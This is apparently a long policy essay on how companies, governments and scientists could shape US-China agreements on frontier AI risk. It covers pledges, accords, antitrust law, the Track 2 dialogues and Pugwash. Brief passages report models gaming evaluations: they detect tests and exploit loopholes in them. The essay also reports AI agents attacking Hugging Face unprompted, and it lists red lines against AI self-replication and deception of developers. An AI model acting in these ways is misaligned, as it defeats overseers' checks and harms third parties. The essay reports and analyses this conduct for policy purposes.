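Executives also answer to shareholders. Lawyers at Holland & Knight list directors' fiduciary duties (their legal obligations to the company and its owners) among the risks of joining a pacing agreement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Unlike a diplomat, who would answer to a government, an executive who accepted a costly limit in a negotiation might have to defend it to investors.

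AI companies' staff don't always share their employers' interests. In July, employees of several companies published a letter asking for tools that would help the world "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". A negotiator who invited only chief executives to speak for the industry might never hear these views.

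Supporters of inclusion can answer that companies will influence an agreement even if they are not invited. According to Il Foglio, reported spending on federal lobbying in the United States was $5.3 billion across all industries in 2025. Excluding developers from a meeting would push more of their lobbying into private calls to the White House. This is a good argument for hearing them openly and publishing what they say, but it does not justify giving them a veto, which is the main power that negotiators have and advisers lack.

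### Private consultation and the state dinner

Governments most often include companies by consulting them privately. Officials ask a developer what its systems can do or whether a proposed rule would work, and the developer answers in confidence. Craig Mundie's informal soundings before the New York talks were a loose version of this.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a more regular arrangement, in which companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Besides the classified hacking tests, the order has the Treasury run a clearinghouse for information about AI and cybersecurity, and it tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting crimes committed with AI. The White House had planned to sign an order in May but cancelled the ceremony after Sacks, who had already left his post, reportedly objected to even a voluntary review.

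The government can use this access to find dangerous hacking skills before criminals do. But developers can decline, and the order covers models intended for public release. OpenAI could have complied fully without showing anyone a research model it meant to keep internal, such as the one in the July test. American officials might also find the results hard to use in talks with China, since the tests are secret.

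Several AI chief executives attended the state dinner for Xi during his September visit to Washington, but neither they nor Amodei, who did not attend, had any reported role in the dialogue between the American and Chinese governments. A guest might have exchanged a few words with Xi, but a dinner invitation doesn't include the chance to comment on a draft agreement. Amodei's absence didn't shut him out of American policy, because he signed an accord with Trump the following Tuesday.

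### Observers at the table

Companies could attend negotiations as observers, without a vote. Observers usually receive a meeting's documents and may speak if the chair allows it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has long let companies take part in its technical work, but only states vote on its treaties. Business groups also attend the UN climate talks as observers.

AI summits have given companies a less formal role. Executives joined political leaders on the second day at Bletchley Park in 2023, when several large developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Velasco and colleagues proposed a core group of countries in which the big developers would have observer status.

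Companies that attend as observers can tell negotiators immediately if a proposed limit would also shut down a hospital's computers, which saves months of correspondence. Other participants can see which companies attended and what they asked for. But the largest firms can most easily afford to send people to every session, and they often dominate the trade associations that represent the other firms. The record in other industries is mixed. Chemical manufacturers helped design inspections for the chemical weapons treaty, whereas American drug companies resisted inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

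Observer status fits some meetings better than others. Engineers from OpenAI and Alibaba could both attend a meeting on methods for testing models without much harm. But neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government would want OpenAI to hear officials discuss a weakness in one of Alibaba's models.

### Pledges from Seoul to the White House

Companies can also sign promises of their own. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI). Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the later four.

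Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would explain which severe risks it considered intolerable and how it would measure whether a model was approaching them. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The promise was strong on paper because it covered development as well as release, but each company chose its own thresholds and could later change them.

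By late 2025, METR, which tracks these frameworks, had found published ones from twelve companies, all of them Seoul signatories and none of them Chinese. Publishing a framework didn't settle whether a company was keeping its commitments. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety tests. Google denied breaking them, and the commitments gave nobody the job of deciding who was right. They probably persuaded some companies to write policies they might not otherwise have written, which has some value, but they could not make the others do so.

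The nearest American equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

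The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any faults;
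- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and according to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms less favorably: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

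The Accord goes further than the Seoul commitments by requiring an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The company also pays for the audit. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow common accounting standards and can face legal penalties if they don't.

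It is hard to credit the Accord with much so far. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But Anthropic's promise to use embedded evaluators came more than two weeks before the signing, and OpenAI had promised to match it. The fairest test will be whether Google, Meta and xAI, which had made no such promise in response to Amodei's essay, give auditors real access.

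### Duties and inspections under national law

A government can avoid relying on promises by passing a law. Most international rules reach private firms this way too.

The European Union has gone furthest in binding AI companies by law. Since August 2025, developers offering models there that were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, test the models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

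The EU's experience suggests how companies can advise on a rule without controlling it. Independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how developers could comply with the EU's AI law, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on drafts. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. Meta refused to sign the finished code, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security, but both still had to obey the law. If companies had a veto in a treaty negotiation, one that objected, as Meta did, could block the text.

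No comparable federal law exists in the United States, so Anthropic has been writing proposals for one. Amodei announced the June proposal in an essay that promised "substantial financial backing" for it and for a policy framework on job losses. According to The Decoder, large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The proposal also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

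In November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. The first three cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. These last two would restrict Anthropic's own research, so they are harder to dismiss as paperwork designed to hurt start-ups. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

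Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments station inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the state and have its legal powers, but under Amodei's voluntary first step, an evaluator from METR can report a problem and can't order a company to fix it. If Congress gave evaluators or a federal agency that power, the American government could promise Beijing more than it can now.

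Scher and Thiergart note that many of their methods for checking on a foreign country would also work for domestic regulation. The United States and China could therefore each begin by requiring records of chip use from their own data centres, which they could then show each other. A government that started this way would still need advice from engineers, but it could also compel companies to answer its questions.

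### Agreements between rival companies

In Amodei's second step, developers agree among themselves, which could be quicker than waiting for Congress. They have a strong reason to want such an agreement, because their situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic would both prefer a slower race. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI can win Anthropic's customers by continuing. If Anthropic continues, OpenAI will fall behind unless it continues too. Anthropic faces the same choice, so both continue.

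Appealing to conscience does little to make AI companies slow down. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, but no developer did (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

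Alaga and Schuett had already designed a way to do this in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then look for a way to reduce the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme has four versions, which differ in who can require a developer to stop. The table gives each version's risk of breaking American competition law, based mainly on Felstead's analysis.

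| Version | Who requires the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nobody; each developer decides under public pressure | Low |
| Agreement among developers | The developers, under a contract with one another | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Moderate |
| Legal requirement | The government | Very low |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider whether there was a good reason. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to release new models for six months, a court might treat that as an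 agreement to limit output.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete for work on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and courts could not make an exception on the ground that competition itself was dangerous.

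Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, in which a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government has promised. Written commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause reliable, but they also make the legal position worse because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

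Developers have some legally safer options. Holland & Knight's lawyers distinguish between agreeing to slow development together and jointly funding safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint funding is much easier to defend, but it wouldn't slow development. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors and could say how they would treat safety agreements.

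Amodei has asked for more than guidance, suggesting government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote to his September essay. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Felstead opposes a general exemption and thinks a law requiring developers to stop at defined levels of capability would be cleaner, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring with one another. He doesn't expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

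An American waiver also wouldn't necessarily protect a pact that affected markets in the European Union or China, since both prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit production or the development of technology. If Anthropic wanted to include Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, it would have to deal with export controls too, which Holland & Knight's lawyers list among the other legal risks. Axios reports that American developers fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone. Companies can't easily solve that problem by contract, so they depend on their governments to secure Chinese participation, the part of the plan that would matter most to them.

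### The Chinese companies

The Chinese government can direct its developers more easily than Washington can. In 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal, and regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. Amodei published a plan that the US president called "sick", and two weeks later they signed an accord. It is hard to imagine Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, doing the same with Xi.

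In some ways, this makes a promise by the Chinese government about its companies easier to enforce than a similar promise by the US government. But Chinese officials still have authority over a technology that their engineers understand better, and they need engineers' advice about as much as American officials do. Outsiders hear little about how Chinese officials get that advice.

Chinese developers have made safety pledges at home as well as in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect data and be more open about their systems. The commitments resemble Western pledges and share the weakness of relying on companies to carry them out. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results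 with a model release, which suggests that many still have much to do to fulfil such pledges.

Americans have trouble asking China's AI companies directly how they test their models. In July 2026, Chinese AI companies refused to meet a group of advisers to the US Congress. The companies may have been following instructions, or may have seen nothing to gain from meeting people who could recommend further restrictions on them. Either way, an American official who wants to know how DeepSeek tests a model will probably have to go through the Chinese government or ask at an unofficial meeting.

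Chinese critics question the motives of American companies much as Karpf does. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, as Stan reports, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and stops being an ordinary technology firm. Both points also apply to China. Moonshot AI would gain from a treaty that did not restrict open-weight models, and a Chinese developer is hardly an ordinary firm if the state tells it whom to meet.

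The CCTV commentary before the New York talks called for American companies to be the first to face the safety, disclosure and audit rules that Washington wanted for others. That would suit Chinese companies and could serve as an excuse for delay. The request is also fair, because the American government can't credibly ask for audits of Chinese companies that it doesn't require of American ones.

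The Accord meets only part of the demand. It promises safety controls and audits, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to show the results to the public or the government. A federal law could require that disclosure and make the audits compulsory. American negotiators could then ask China to impose the same duties on DeepSeek and Moonshot, and China would find it harder to object that the rules applied only to its companies.

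## What independent researchers add

If the United States and China both made audits compulsory, they would still have to agree on what auditors should look for. An American auditor might fail a model for helping a terrorist design a pathogen, and a Chinese auditor might fail the same model for insulting the Communist Party. Scientists and policy researchers outside the two governments think they can narrow such differences. They see three jobs for themselves: working out which risks are real, designing tests and checks that both countries would accept, and staying in contact when officials stop talking.

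### One account of the risks

The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt at the first job. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for it in 2023, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain has promised to provide the report's secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international home for it (UK government, 2025).

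The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first edition, let Yoshua Bengio choose the writers and settle the final wording. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. If the members can't agree, Bengio decides, and those who still object can record their view in a footnote or an appendix. The rules forbid policy recommendations.

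The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments far more power, because they approve each report's summary line by line. A government can hold up a sentence it dislikes, but it can't easily disown the findings once it has approved the summary. Bengio's method is faster and protects the writers from diplomatic pressure, but no government has to endorse the result.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) limits its panel's role to "technical feedback only". The published list of countries and organisations that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, which did not back this edition. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed a draft, but no Chinese developer is listed among the industry reviewers. The writing group has one member from Concordia AI in Beijing, and every other institution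 it lists is in Europe or North America. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, served as senior advisers, but a Chinese official could still see the report as a Western document, even while accepting every finding.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, which an agreement would probably cover. Its most useful finding for negotiators may be that models now more often detect that they are being tested, or exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. Any agreement that relies on tests before release would have this problem, whichever country ran them.

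In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel, along with the Global Dialogue. The panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general nominates them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Americans and Chinese can therefore fill at most four seats, although their companies build most frontier systems.

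The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities (United Nations, 2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Oweke argues in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel can give governments a shared basis for policy only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Choosing members from every region helps with legitimacy, and Beijing should find a UN panel easier to accept than Bengio's report, which has a British secretariat. But Bengio can choose specialists, in AI deception for example, even if their country already has two seats.

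Even a report that both governments accepted wouldn't settle what they mean by safety. Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Officials can keep using a term in their own way even after scientists have defined it carefully.

### Tests that both countries could run

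The clearest Chinese contribution to the second job came in July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards before release, while one that crosses the red line is too dangerous to release or develop further. The laboratory's researchers then tested recent models. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Evaluators can learn little about today's models from those results, which predate Mythos, but they can still use the method.

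Both organisations are Chinese, so this was not joint work between the two countries. But the framework closely resembles those that Western developers wrote after the Seoul summit, with thresholds, tests and a point at which the developer stops, so an American evaluator would find most of it familiar. This matters for an agreement because the two countries could discuss where to put the red line for biological weapons without first debating whether to have one.

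American and Chinese researchers have worked together on what to study. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that produced a list of research priorities on assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them. According to Euronews (2025), the conference was attended by representatives of 11 governments, including those of the United States and China, and by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the list to account for autonomous agents and growing misuse. The list is a modest achievement, because people agree much more easily on which questions to study than on which answers should stop a release. It still gives American and Chinese laboratories a reason to exchange findings without either government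 having to approve it as policy.

Going further would be easiest with open-weight models. CAISI, the American testing office, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download the same model from Moonshot AI, run the same test and compare scores without sharing any secrets. If the scores differed, they could find out whether one team had written better prompts or the model had recognised one of the tests. Proprietary models will be harder. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. OpenAI is unlikely to let a laboratory in Shanghai test its models if it can't reach an agreement with a company in its own city.

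Verification has progressed less than testing. Researchers have described ways to count chips and check what they are doing, but the two governments have not announced a joint trial of any of these methods.

### A network in Beijing and an agency in Washington

If CAISI looked for a Chinese counterpart, it would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. Eight bodies founded it in February 2025, during the Paris summit. They include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two institutes linked to the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that its Chinese name more accurately calls it a network rather than an association. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* found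 no secretariat or executive body, and CnAISDA uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the arrangement suits Beijing because it lets China speak in international discussions without imposing new safety tests on its developers, and spares the government from choosing one institution over the others. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but couldn't establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government.

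This creates practical difficulties for an American agency. Suppose CAISI found that a Chinese model gave working instructions for making a nerve agent, and wanted to tell someone in China privately. If it wrote to CnAISDA, it might be writing to eight institutions at once, including the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also provides testing services to the military industry. CnAISDA couldn't order the developer to fix the fault, and CAISI wouldn't know whether any reply represented the Chinese government's position. CAISI can't give developers orders either, but it is clearly part of the US government.

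A loose network can still bring together people who would find it hard to meet in a ministry. On 18 July 2026, during Shanghai's World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed evening session on testing methods and on whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. More than 70 people came, including members of an American delegation and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao opened the session by naming misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of risk.

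Two days earlier, 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in the same city. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. By July that hadn't obviously happened, since CnAISDA still described itself as representing China.

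### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao also started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Bengio, Zhang and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss one subject for a few days and then sign a statement.

| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
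| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

The Beijing statement, the boldest, would prohibit systems that can replicate, improve themselves or seek power on their own, that deceive their makers, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes their suggestion that countries could refuse market access to developers that don't meet common standards.

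The London statement was narrower and more urgent, warning that within a year, non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. The English text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises are not enough.

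Short statements can also keep up with the technology better than an annual report. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In April, Bengio signed a statement saying that frontier systems already did coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. The two claims use different standards, since a system may complete a long task sometimes before it can do so reliably, but Anthropic also introduced Mythos between the two.

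It is harder to show that governments took up any of this. The IDAIS page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* says that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing red lines, but that is not a commitment, and the organisers who wrote the page are not neutral. None of the American and Chinese announcements of 2026 included such a prohibition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which is close to what the scientists had wanted to rule out. A much-publicised call for red lines in September 2025 shared many signatories with the Beijing statement, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the call didn't specify what the lines should be.

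There is better evidence of influence inside China. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA back to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI in the late 2010s. They argue that invitations to Bletchley Park, and Chinese signatures on a global statement about extinction risk, made safety a more respectable subject in Chinese policy. They also thought a 2025 speech by Xi suggested that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling that year for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants a treaty, so it has reason to read such remarks hopefully. Singer and colleagues are more cautious, and suspect that Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global discussions.

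On the American side, there was some overlap with the London statement a month later, when Bessent came out of the Beijing summit describing a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The scientists may have contributed, but Mythos is a simpler explanation because it had alarmed both scientists and officials.

### Talking while the governments don't

The third job was easiest to see between Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima in November 2024 and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two governments held no further official talks on AI risk in those eighteen months, but unofficial meetings continued. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counts twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. In October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for four days for their group's eighth round of talks and agreed on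 a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

Such meetings can prepare official ones. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander credit a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019 with laying the groundwork for the Geneva talks. Both have published with Brookings, so they may not be impartial. Even if they are right, the dialogue's contribution was modest, because the Geneva talks achieved little.

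Kimmel's survey of September 2026 suggests why years of unofficial talks may lead to so little. Participants rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a dialogue between governments would make real progress, and on how much each topic matters for reducing serious risks. The seven former American officials, who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, put only two topics above 50% for feasibility. The six people from Track 2 and safety work were more hopeful about nearly all twelve. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, so they seem to disagree more about diplomacy than about AI.

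A survey of thirteen people can't show much more than that. If former officials in general were evenly divided on a topic, seven of them chosen at random would still split at least five to two about 45% of the time. Kimmel also found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, not at random. The exact ranking of the topics therefore means little. The difference between the groups is more believable because it runs the same way on nearly every topic, though the same few people gave all the ratings. This difference may partly reflect who stays in each line of work, since someone who thought unofficial dialogue was hopeless would probably have stopped attending. Because the former officials were all American, the survey doesn't show what Chinese negotiators think is feasible.

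Kimmel suggests an easy way for researchers to inform officials without having a seat in the talks. After the May summit, the US government invited public comments on a planned US-China Board of Trade. It could do the same for AI, asking which safety efforts would fail without the Chinese government's involvement and what the early warning signs are in new open-weight models.

### Whom the researchers answer to

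The researchers at these meetings are often not independent of AI companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. Their signatures add some weight to the statements, because their companies would have to obey the red lines. But people with a commercial stake may also have helped decide what the statements left out.

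Several of the Chinese participants are close to the state. Fu Ying, who has signed most of the statements, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, so these are useful people to convince. But an American official can't be sure whether Fu is giving her own opinion or testing reactions to Beijing's. The state can also stop people from attending. In 2025 it told leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

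American participants may face suspicion too. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials told Chow (2026) that official safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for holding talks, but it also gives Chinese security officials reason to wonder whether visiting American professors report to Washington.

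### What the Pugwash scientists achieved

In their statement, published by IDAIS, the scientists who met in Beijing claimed a Cold War precedent, saying that scientists and governments had worked together across borders and helped to prevent a nuclear war. The best-known scientific part of that cooperation was the Pugwash conferences. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals and kept meeting through the worst years of the Cold War. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, though the prize is poor evidence of its influence.

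The talks on a nuclear test ban provide better evidence. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit Soviet territory to tell secret underground tests from earthquakes, but the Soviet government regarded the visits as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors called "black boxes". In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year.

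So an idea from an unofficial meeting reached both leaders within four months. It didn't produce the ban its inventors wanted, because the Americans insisted on more inspections. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

Historians find it harder to measure Pugwash's influence on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists had spent years telling Soviet colleagues that such defences would only provoke the other side to build more missiles. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier in 1967, the premier rejected it, yet his government signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists helped change Soviet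 minds. The Soviet government also had other reasons to sign, including the cost of the defences and fear of the American programme, so the scientists probably deserve some, but not most, of the credit.

Pugwash contacts also carried messages between governments. In 1967 a French biologist from the conferences and a friend of his who knew Ho Chi Minh took proposals from Washington to Hanoi. They worked with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The effort collapsed within months because the two governments' positions were too far apart.

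The AI scientists lack two advantages that the Pugwash scientists had. Some American participants in Pugwash, such as Jerome Wiesner, were close to power. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser soon after attending a conference in Moscow. Yao and Xue may have comparable access in Beijing, but none of the Western scientists who lead the dialogues has an equivalent position under Trump. The scientists of 1962 could also study earthquakes without permission from anyone who built bombs. Bengio can't examine the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack unless OpenAI lets him. Even an independent scientist who designed a good test for that model couldn't run it without the company's permission or a law that required access.

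## How much an agreement loses when one actor stays outside

How much an agreement loses when one actor stays outside depends on what the others have agreed to do. An agreement on testing methods would lose some of its value if OpenAI refused to let outside scientists test its models, but the scientists could still test other companies' models. By contrast, a pause in frontier training would have little value if OpenAI ignored it.

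### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

Global public goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped to supply them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted these goods by whose efforts determine whether they are supplied.

Some goods depend on the best single effort. When one neighbour sees smoke and calls the fire brigade, the whole street benefits, and a second call adds nothing. Similarly, one country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid and save everyone.

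Other agreements depend on total effort. In a drought, the level of the reservoir depends on how much water all the households save together, so one family that leaves a hose running lowers it only a little. Limiting climate change works the same way. According to a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter.

In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on the least careful actor. If one tenant props open the front door of a block of flats, a burglar can get in however careful the other tenants are. Polio is a global example, since the virus can spread again from the last country that still has it.

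Suppose ten countries each make an effort of 1, and then one of them stops. With a best-effort good, the result is the largest effort, which is still 1. With a total-effort good, it is the sum, which falls from 10 to 9. With a weakest-link good, it is the smallest effort, which falls from 1 to 0.

An outsider can undermine an AI agreement only if it is capable of doing the damage the agreement is meant to prevent. Monaco can't break a pause in frontier training because it doesn't have the chips. The weakest link is the least careful of the capable actors, and more actors will become capable as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

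### Five agreements

An incident channel comes closest to a total-effort good. If France stays out of the channel between Washington and Beijing, the two governments lose any warnings about French systems, but they can still use it to warn each other about their own. However, the channel depends on reports from developers.

Shared testing methods are mostly a best-effort good, since one institute can write a good test and others can copy it. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes together examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and didn't need an agreement with China to do so. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. But the institutes could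 run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, so its developer's cooperation would probably have helped.

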